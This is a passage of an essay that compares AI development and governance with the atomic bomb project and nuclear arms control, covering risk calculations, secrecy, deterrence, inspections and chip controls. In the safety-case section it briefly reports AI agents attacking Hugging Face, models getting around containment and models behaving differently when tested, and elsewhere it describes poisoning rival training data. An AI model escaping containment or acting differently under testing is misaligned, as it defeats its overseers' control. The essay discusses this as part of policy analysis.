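A model only a few months behind can also be considerably less capable than the current best. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index in June, matching an OpenAI model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored 60.

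Models can compete for customers without being the best. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. This revenue shows that customers will pay a lot for a lead of a few months, but it equals only about 0.2% of American national output. If a company needs three years to reorganise its work around AI, starting with a model that is four months old makes little difference, but a few months could matter much more in a cyber attack.

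The evidence on adoption does not clearly favour either country. In the United States, 62% of people said they used generative AI in May 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the 18% of firms that used AI around the start of the year accounted for 32% of employment. Their share of employment was higher because large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). But 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, such as sales. Only about 10% of businesses responded to the survey behind these figures, according to the National Academies, so the results could be misleading if AI users were more willing to respond.

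The United States and China both fare worse in Microsoft's international comparison. Microsoft ranked the United States 24th by the share of people who used generative AI in the second half of 2025, according to AI Magazine's *Microsoft*. In early 2026, when Microsoft counted people who used AI for at least 90 minutes a month, both countries lagged behind, according to IP CloseUp's *Surprise Stats* (2026). Microsoft's estimates for China are less certain because it relies heavily on data from its own products. The ranking is also a poor guide to national power, since the United Arab Emirates came first.

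CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that American firms are ahead in cloud computing, through which most companies access AI, and that low cloud adoption in China makes it harder to deploy and update AI systems. Pearls and Irritations' *America builds AI, China uses it to transform systems*, an opinion article, argues instead that China is taking the lead in using AI. China does automate its factories faster. It installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Many of these robots, however, repeat fixed movements and use little AI. Whether the robots prove a greater advantage than the American lead in cloud computing will depend on whether AI raises productivity mainly in factories or in offices.

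## Building the atomic bomb, 1933–1954

Steam and electricity took decades to change the balance of power. The atomic bomb changed it less than 12 years after the most eminent nuclear physicist of the day had dismissed atomic power. The scientists who built the bomb had to judge, without a precedent, whether it was possible, what it would cost and whether testing it might destroy the world. AI developers face a similar difficulty, so they can benefit from knowing which of these judgments were sound.

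### From "moonshine" to the first test

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of British scientists that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had recently left Germany, read about the speech in a newspaper. That day or soon after, while crossing a London street, he thought of a way to get power from atoms. If an element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the number of reactions could double at every step. About 80 doublings would reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

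Szilárd did not know which element would behave like this. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome split uranium atoms in 1934 but thought they had made new, heavier elements, and Fermi won a Nobel Prize for the supposed discovery. The German chemist Otto Hahn identified the splitting, or fission, in December 1938. After the news came out, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). The United States tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945.

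*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) retells the story of Rutherford and Szilárd and says that AI is now at a similar stage. Ord draws a narrower lesson, that a confident dismissal by a famous expert is much weaker evidence than it sounds. This seems right about Rutherford. He knew of no law of physics that ruled out atomic power, only that every method anyone had tried of firing particles at atoms used more energy than it released.

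People repeat the story because Rutherford was wrong, so it does not show how often experts are wrong when they call something impossible. Nobody tells stories about the physicists who correctly dismissed perpetual motion machines. Rutherford may not have believed what he said. Ord cites evidence that Rutherford privately warned a minister at the War Office that nuclear energy might one day be decisive in war.

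Later forecasts are a better test because they included numbers. The first published estimate of the critical mass, the amount of material needed to sustain a chain reaction, appeared in May 1939 and was 44 tons. Nine months later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a pound or two of nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form that fissions easily, would be enough. The British government set up the MAUD committee to investigate. The table compares the committee's July 1941 report with Ord's figures for the American uranium bomb.

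| Quantity | MAUD forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in one bomb | 10 kg | About 51 kg, though less would have worked |
| Explosive yield, in tons of TNT | 3,600 | About 13,000 |
| Cost of the plant | $20 million | At least $870 million |
| Running cost per bomb | $1.4 million | About $97 million |

The committee's physics estimates were correct to within a factor of about five, but it underestimated the costs by a factor of 40 to 70. Physicists could study neutrons in a laboratory, whereas nobody had separated uranium-235 on an industrial scale. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had said in 1939 that a bomb would require turning the United States into a huge factory. He exaggerated, since the project employed about 0.2% of American workers at its peak, but he had a better sense of the effort than the committee did.

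### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer and a group of theorists were studying how a fission bomb might set off a hydrogen bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, pointed out that either bomb would produce heat without precedent on Earth, which might cause nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the oceans to fuse. If each reaction released enough heat to cause more, fusion would spread around the planet. Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

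Further calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that this could not happen. Three of the project's scientists set out the reasoning in a report of 1946, and Discover Magazine's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that energy losses always outweigh the gains. They compared the two at each temperature. A given volume of hot air produces energy at the rate

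*P* = ½ *n*² ⟨*σv*⟩ *Q*,

where *n* is the number of nitrogen nuclei per unit of volume, *σ* is the target area that one nucleus presents to another, *v* is the speed at which they meet, and *Q* is the energy that one reaction releases. The angle brackets mean an average over all the collisions. Hot air loses energy mainly because its electrons give off radiation as they pass close to nuclei, and this radiation escapes through the surrounding air. If *L* is the rate of loss, the safety factor is *L*/*P*, and the fire can spread only where this is less than 1.

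Nobody had measured *σ* for nitrogen, so the scientists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They gave each nucleus the largest plausible target area and assumed that all the energy released would stay where it could heat the air. The safety factor still never fell below about 1.6, and it was that low only above 100 billion degrees. To heat enough air to that temperature, a fission bomb would have needed to consume more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium without wasting any energy. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium. In a larger mass of hot air, the electrons would also pass extra energy to the escaping radiation, increasing the losses.

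This argument is strong because it puts an upper limit on the danger, so it doesn't depend on a best guess being right. The scientists still called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

Accounts differ on how much risk they accepted. In a 1959 magazine article based on an interview with Compton, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, said in a 1991 interview that Emil Konopinski, another physicist on the project, had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible" (quoted by undefined314, a physics forum user). Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023) recounts how the worry returned in the 1970s after an essay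 in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

Compton and Bethe could both be right if three in a million was the most that Compton would have tolerated, not anyone's estimate. The 1946 report contains no probability, though people often repeat the figure as an estimate. As a limit, it corresponds to about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion or so people alive in 1945, fewer than the war killed on an average day. However, this comparison leaves out the later generations who would never have been born, and most of the people at risk had no say. Ord doubts that one country, let alone a few scientists, had the right to decide for everyone else whether the checking was thorough enough.

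He also points out that the calculation itself could have been wrong. If the argument was sound, the risk was practically zero, so nearly all the risk came from the possibility of a mistake:

risk = (chance of a serious flaw in the argument) × (chance of ignition if there is one).

If the chance of a serious flaw had been 1% and the chance of ignition given a flaw had been one in a thousand, the risk would have been one in 100,000, more than three times Compton's limit. Secrecy made a flaw harder to find because no outside physicist could review the work, and the reviewers inside the project wanted the bomb to succeed.

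American caution would not have protected anyone from a reckless German test. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg gave him no final answer when he asked whether scientists could be certain of keeping a chain reaction under control. Speer also recalled that Hitler sometimes joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire.

### Castle Bravo

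In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 5 megatons, equal to 5 million tons of TNT, but the bomb produced about 15. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that neutrons would turn lithium-6 into tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily, but they assumed that lithium-7 would contribute nothing. However, a fast neutron can break lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. According to Ord, the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6.

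Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that September. Ord calls this a minor international incident, which understates the effect on islanders who had to leave their homes.

Ord thinks Bravo should lower our confidence in the ignition calculation. The same laboratory had spent longer on the Bravo prediction and knew more about fusion by then, but it still made a major error. However, the Bravo prediction was a best estimate, so missing one reaction was enough to make it wrong. The ignition calculation set an upper limit by assuming that nitrogen nuclei reacted about as often as their size allowed, which left room for undiscovered nitrogen reactions. An upper limit is safer than an estimate, but it covers only the processes that physicists consider, and Bravo is good evidence that excellent physicists can leave out one that matters.

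### What secrecy achieved

Szilárd had worried about a German bomb from the start. Katja Grace, a researcher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, studied his efforts, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her findings. Szilárd applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and later gave it to the British Admiralty. The patent neither hid the idea nor interested the military in it, and Grace could not establish which he had intended.

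In March 1939 Szilárd, Teller and Fermi met to decide whether to publish their work on chain reactions. Fermi wanted to publish, but he lost the vote and kept quiet. He and Szilárd each thought he was the cautious one, because Fermi took caution to mean playing down a possibility that might come to nothing, while Szilárd took it to mean assuming that a chain reaction would work and preparing for the consequences. Ord has noticed the same misunderstanding in debates about AI, where researchers think the conservative assumption is slow progress and safety specialists think it is fast progress.

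Joliot-Curie, in Paris, refused to withhold his results. In March and April his team published evidence that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and Grace concludes that this led several powers to start weapons programmes. This kind of secrecy fails if even one group publishes. If ten laboratories decide independently and each has a 10% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

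Szilárd had more success inside the United States, where he persuaded Fermi to withhold his finding that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly, so they relied on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Secrecy may have done little to keep the Germans from correcting their error, because Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement in a leading American journal in 1940 and the Germans seem not to have noticed. Grace thinks Szilárd probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered because the project was far behind for other reasons.

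The Soviet Union got much of what it needed from spies. John Cairncross, a British civil servant, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, at about the time American scientists learned its contents. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, later supplied a detailed design of the plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years. Attempts at secrecy also revealed information. Soviet scientists guessed that an American project existed when well-known physicists stopped appearing in the journals. After the war they compared two editions of an official American report and learned about a serious problem with reactors from a sentence that the censors had removed.

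Ord infers that an AI company should not plan to put off working out how to control a very powerful system until just before the end of the project. Key ideas from Los Alamos reached the Soviet Union within about two months to two years, and a company with equally good security would have only that long before its rivals caught up. His advice makes sense even without spies, since Epoch AI estimates that the best downloadable models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Theft could also matter more for AI, because a thief needs only computers to run a stolen model, whereas the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors.

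Secrecy also helped keep the scientists out of decisions about the bomb. In 1941 President Roosevelt restricted nuclear policy to a small committee, and his adviser Vannevar Bush told the scientists not to discuss policy. In 1944 Bohr interested Roosevelt in trying to prevent an arms race by telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, but Churchill rejected the idea. In July 1945 Szilárd and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen the full surrender terms and refused them. The petition never reached Truman, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, dismissed many of its signers.

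Ord thinks excluding the scientists was a large mistake, because they had thought about the bomb's consequences for longer than most politicians. His case for listening to them is stronger than the case for any particular proposal. Nobody knows whether Bohr's plan would have prevented the arms race, and the postwar Baruch Plan for international control failed. Hatz cites a related argument by Zaidi and Dafoe that secrecy damages both deliberation within a government and the trust governments need to cooperate with each other.

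### A sudden jump in explosive power

Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the electrons of atoms, while fission releases the far greater energy that holds nuclei together. Ord calculates that the plutonium in a bomb was about three million times as explosive as the same weight of TNT. The whole Nagasaki bomb, including its casing and conventional explosives, weighed about 4.7 tonnes and exploded with the force of 21,000 tons of TNT, about 4,500 times the force of its own weight in TNT.

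There was no such jump in explosive power per dollar. Another Nagasaki bomb would probably have cost more than an equivalent amount of TNT, although a single aircraft could deliver it. Whether a technology has jumped can therefore depend on the measure. For example, an AI system might suddenly become able to do a task that no earlier system could, yet cost as much as the people who already do it.

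The atomic bomb shows that a technology can improve abruptly, and some people cite it to show that AI could too. But it isn't evidence of how often abrupt jumps happen. An example chosen because it jumped will always include a jump, whether jumps happen in one technology out of three or one out of a thousand. We could estimate the frequency only from a set of technologies chosen without regard to whether they jumped.

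### How AI developers assess risk

The ignition calculation succeeded because physicists knew how air gains and loses heat and could deliberately overstate the danger. The Bravo prediction failed because it left out a reaction. AI developers can easily make a similar omission, but they cannot yet do the equivalent of the ignition calculation, because nobody can use a model's size and training data to calculate an upper limit on the harm it could do.

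Developers rely mainly on capability tests, in which they give a model a dangerous task, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and see whether it succeeds. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers' policies typically call for tests during training and before and after release, and for a halt if safeguards are inadequate. A model that succeeds has the capability, but one that fails might still succeed for someone with better tools or instructions.

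Tests are also a poor way to rule out rare behaviour. If a model does nothing dangerous in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of dangerous behaviour is about 3/*n*. A developer who wanted to meet Compton's limit of three in a million this way would need about a million trials without a failure. The trials would have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave the same when it could tell it was being tested.

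A safety case combines tests with other evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

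In September 2026, two months after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed applying the idea to training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. Several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time.

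According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company had since cut its training systems off from the internet and was using its strongest models to look for ways out. This resembles Ord's suggestion that the bomb project should have had a "red team" to make the best case against going ahead, except that OpenAI's models test the barriers around a system, not the argument for proceeding. The reviewers OpenAI names are its own staff, an internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board, so the process has some of the weakness of the wartime calculation.

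AI developers have one advantage over the bomb's designers, which is that they can inspect a model during training and stop, while nobody could stop a nuclear explosion once it had begun. But each new model may be able to do things that the last safety case did not consider, whereas the properties of nitrogen did not change between 1942 and 1945. A model may also find ways around its safeguards. OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack showed that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

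If Castle Bravo is a good precedent, most serious AI accidents will come from dangers that the developer's assessment left out, rather than from listed dangers that proved worse than the tests suggested. Investigators could check this by comparing each accident with the safety case written beforehand, if companies let them read it. If most accidents involve listed dangers, developers would gain more from better tests and stronger safeguards than from searching for dangers they missed.

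## Nuclear weapons between states since 1945

For four years after its first test, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, and from then on each government had to consider how the other could retaliate. They never fought a nuclear war. People who worry about an AI race between the United States and China would like to apply whatever prevented one, so it matters how much was due to deterrence and how much to luck.

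### The security dilemma and deterrence

A state that arms to protect itself also makes its rivals less safe. They arm in response, and everyone may end up in more danger. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it can arise even when no one wants a war. In 1960 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build more. The Soviet Union had only a handful, but the American buildup gave it good reason to catch up.

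Deterrence means preventing an attack by the threat of unacceptable retaliation. Suppose a leader expects to gain *G* from an attack, would lose *C* if the victim retaliated, and gives retaliation a probability of *p*. The attack makes sense only if

*G* > *p* × *C*.

If the cost of retaliation (*C*) is a hundred times the gain from attacking (*G*), even a 2% chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. Nuclear weapons made *C* enormous, because a few hydrogen bombs could destroy a country's largest cities within hours. This calculation assumes that the attacking country's leader weighs the costs calmly and that the victim would know whom to retaliate against.

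The value of *p* depends on how many of the victim's weapons would survive a surprise attack, which can be far fewer than it owns. In the 1970s both sides began to put several warheads on each missile. A missile with ten warheads could aim two at each of five enemy silos. If each warhead had an 80% chance of destroying its target, a silo would have a 4% chance of surviving both. One missile would therefore destroy 4.8 enemy missiles on average, which gave an advantage to whichever side fired first. Submarines reduced the temptation to strike first, because no attacker could expect to find them all, but missile defences increased it, because they might stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. The superpowers therefore agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 to leave themselves almost undefended against missiles.

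The table uses estimates from the Federation of American Scientists and, for 2025, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. It leaves out retired warheads that have not yet been dismantled.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet or Russian warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1962 | 25,500 | 3,300 |
| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,200 |
| 2025 | 3,700 | 4,300 |

The number of nuclear warheads in the world, including retired ones, peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 and was about 12,240 in January 2025. The United States and Russia hold roughly 87% of them, according to *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm*, a Vietnamese news report from Tuổi Trẻ.

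A few hundred warheads could have destroyed the other side's cities, but arsenals grew far larger, partly because planners also targeted the other side's weapons. Each new Soviet missile gave the Americans another target, and the warheads they ordered to cover it looked to the Soviet Union like preparation for a first strike. This feedback loop weakened in the 1980s. In November 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits their statement with preparing the way for a 1987 treaty that abolished a class of missiles and for the large cuts in the 1991 START I treaty. The weakness of the Soviet economy and Gorbachev's wish for reform probably mattered more than the statement's wording.

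### Waltz, Sagan and the false alarms

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that nuclear weapons make governments careful. Leaders often start conventional wars because they misjudge who will win. They don't need such precise judgment to see the danger of attacking a nuclear power, since a few surviving bombs could do more damage to their country than any conquest is worth. Waltz thought that even harsh and unstable governments would see this, because they want to survive, and concluded that a slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer.

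The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 partly supports him. To end it, Nikita Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, while John F. Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. But nuclear powers have fought each other on a smaller scale. Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought over Kargil, in Kashmir, in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Pakistan's commanders may have taken the risk partly because they expected fear of escalation to restrain India, in which case deterrence made a small war easier to start.

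Nuclear deterrence may also be only part of the reason there have been no large wars. Another political scientist, John Mueller, argues that the great powers had learned enough from two world wars to avoid a third, with or without nuclear weapons. Still, it is hard to believe that the bomb made no difference in 1962.

Scott Sagan, Waltz's main opponent in this debate, argues that leaders may be cautious, but the large military organisations that handle the weapons every day follow routines, protect their reputations and make mistakes. His book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes a string of dangerous incidents in the American forces, many of them little known until then, and some of which began with a safety measure. From 1961 a B-52 bomber patrolled above the early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that its crew could report whether the base still existed if contact with it failed.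 In January 1968 a bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off but did not cause a nuclear explosion. If they had, the United States would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber together, just as it would have in a Soviet attack.

Warning systems also failed. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on live American displays as a massive Soviet attack, and fighters took off before officers had confirmed that the satellites and radars showed nothing. In the best-known case, shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet computers at a bunker near Moscow reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would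 involve hundreds of missiles, and he distrusted the new satellites, which had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for ground radar before acting, so we can't say that a different report would have led to war. But a mistake that night was more dangerous than usual, because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier and Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack.

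Waltz could answer that the safeguards held every time, but Sagan could reply that a few successes prove little, and the arithmetic supports his point. If there have been ten alarms serious enough to start a war and none did, the chance of war per alarm could still be as high as about 26% (the 95% upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Waltz better explains why leaders don't choose nuclear war, but the deterrence he describes offers little protection against a war that begins with an error.

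### What 81 years without nuclear war prove

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 9 August 1945. One way to turn this record into a forecast is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in the 18th century. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule gives the chance that it happens in the next trial as

(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

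After 81 years without a nuclear war, the chance of one in the coming year is 1/83, or about 1.2%. The same reasoning gives an even chance of at least one in the next 81 years.

If nuclear wars occur at a constant average rate of *λ* a year, the chance of 81 years without one is e^(−81*λ*). This falls to 5% when *λ* is about 0.037, so rates up to about 3.7% a year are compatible with this record at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of a nuclear war within ten years would be 31%. A rate of one in a million a year is also compatible with the record. The record is strong evidence against a rate of 10% a year, which would give only a 0.03% chance of 81 years without a nuclear war.

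Both calculations treat every year as equally dangerous and independent of the others, although 1962 was surely more dangerous than 1995. They also count the years before August 1949, when only one country had the bomb. The upper limit is 3.9% without those years. Laplace's rule also assumes that, before seeing any evidence, we considered every annual probability from 0 to 100% equally likely. That is a strange assumption to make about nuclear war. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.6% instead of 1.2%. The estimate is mainly useful for showing that the record can't support a claim of near-certain safety.

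Survivorship bias weakens the evidence further, but only partly, because a nuclear war would probably have left many survivors. If a war would have halved the number of people alive today, and we treat ourselves as a random sample of everyone who might have been alive now, with or without a war, the upper limit rises from 3.7% to about 4.5%. Philosophers disagree about whether this correction is right, since our existence may itself be evidence that the risk was low.

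### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments also tried to remove the danger by agreement. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs once the system worked. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, with inspections to come later.

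Hatz summarises two explanations of the plan's failure. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point to growing Cold War tension, reluctance to give up sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. This suspicion is understandable because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Afterwards, only the Americans would have known from experience how to build more.

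The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required much less. The five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons for the time being but promised to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. The other members promised not to acquire any, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Neither had to trust the other with its survival, because both kept their arsenals.

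In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Nine have them today. Of these, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty is only part of the reason the number stayed low, since West Germany and Japan also had American protection and many countries never wanted a bomb.

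### What inspectors can measure

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, checks that members without nuclear weapons don't divert material to make them. Its inspectors weigh and sample uranium and plutonium, seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces for particles that reveal how far someone has enriched uranium. Their basic calculation works like a bank reconciliation:

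missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. Inspectors can notice the loss of much less than that at a small research centre. Losses are harder to detect at a large plant that processes 8,000 kilograms a year, because a measurement error of 1% amounts to 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors therefore rely on cameras and seals as well as the accounts.

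Inspectors can also count only what they know about. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq secretly pursued a bomb while inspectors visited its declared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency responded with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it.

The New START treaty, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. To verify compliance, inspectors from each country could visit the other's bases and count the warheads on a chosen missile. These visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

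New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty has replaced it. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked. Russia offered to keep to the treaty's warhead limits for another year but says Washington did not reply, according to Tuổi Trẻ. The American government wants China to join any new agreement, but China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller.

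In November the leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen and repeated the Reagan–Gorbachev declaration. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no negotiations on limits. The two largest arsenals therefore have no binding limits or inspections, which makes them an awkward model for AI at present.

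### An international atomic agency for AI

In 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency would inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. The best argument for it is that rivals who distrust each other's claims may accept a neutral body's measurements. Training the largest models also takes data centres that use as much electricity as a city, so the agency could at least find them.

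One objection to an AI agency modeled on the IAEA is that a model is information, so copying it leaves no missing material for inspectors to detect. A more serious objection is that the IAEA mainly inspects countries that have renounced nuclear weapons. It has never inspected the American or Soviet arsenals, and the nuclear powers admit it to civilian sites only voluntarily. An AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China, because they have the leading developers. This would make it much closer to the Baruch Plan than to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

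Neither the United States nor China seems ready for an international agency with the power to inspect AI laboratories. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi has urged the United Nations to take a leading role, but that is far from inviting inspectors into Chinese laboratories. An agency that developed common tests and investigated accidents could still be useful, and it might gain powers later, as the IAEA did.

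### Controlling chips like uranium

Girish Sastry and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argue that AI chips suit regulation because governments can detect, count and withhold them, and because very few companies can make them. After studying the record of nuclear inspections, Mauricio Baker concluded in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that checking a treaty on large-scale AI training could become about as manageable as checking past nuclear treaties if governments prepare. They would need secure ways to inspect chips without exposing commercial secrets, and a basic inspection system that they could expand quickly.

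The chips needed for a large AI training run would be harder to hide from inspectors than 8 kilograms of plutonium. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. Assuming developers achieve 40% of that in practice, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy roughly 29,000 chips for 100 days.

The main weakness of chip controls is that the number of chips needed keeps falling. The physics of fission does not change, but if better training methods halve the computation needed each year, the same training run would take only about 3,600 chips after three years. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Developers can also rent chips in another country over the internet, whereas nobody can enrich uranium remotely. Chip controls could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability, perhaps long enough to prepare defences, but they can't stop it as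 reliably as uranium controls can stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

The politics also differ, because the superpowers jointly kept nuclear material from other countries, while the United States is using chip controls against its main rival. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that on 16 November 2026, days before Trump met Xi, Washington announced new licence requirements for advanced chips shipped to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese firms from using them there. China threatened countermeasures. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of the H200 chips it may still buy because it is trying to build its own. He thinks China is many years behind. If it catches up, the Americans will no longer be able to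 enforce a limit by withholding chips, and China will have little reason to let them count the chips it makes.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states rely on threats to deter one another. During the Cold War, "mutual assured destruction" meant that each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. They argue that a similar situation, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), already exists in AI. A state that tried to dominate the world with superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and expecting this should deter every state from trying.

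Hendrycks and colleagues describe a state escalating from spying on a rival's project to secretly corrupting its training data or bribing an insider, then to openly attacking its computers or power supply, and then to bombing the data centre. The strongest argument for MAIM is that it needs no treaty and no trust. Data centres are large and fragile, and burying one could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the threat safer by placing data centres far from cities, stating clearly what would provoke an attack and allowing inspections. They also suggest an agreement, similar to the ABM Treaty, in which states would promise not to fortify their most important targets.

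The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because of timing. A nuclear power threatens to respond to an attack, which everyone would notice. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state has to act before the harm occurs, based on a guess about what a rival's project will become. Suppose intelligence agencies examine 100 projects, of which two are real attempts at dominance. They correctly flag real attempts 90% of the time and wrongly flag harmless projects 5% of the time. On average, they would flag 1.8 real attempts and 4.9 harmless projects, so about 73% of the sabotage would hit harmless projects. Even a spy with full access to a project might not know how capable its model will be before the developer does.

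The closest precedent for MAIM is preventive attack, which has a mixed record. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then expanded its secret work on a bomb. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, delayed Iran's programme without ending it. Neither target belonged to a nuclear power. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, but held back. A threat to bomb a data centre in a country that can answer with nuclear missiles is hard to believe, partly because of ordinary nuclear deterrence. Secret sabotage is more plausible, but the target may simply try again if it doesn't discover the sabotage, and may retaliate if it does.

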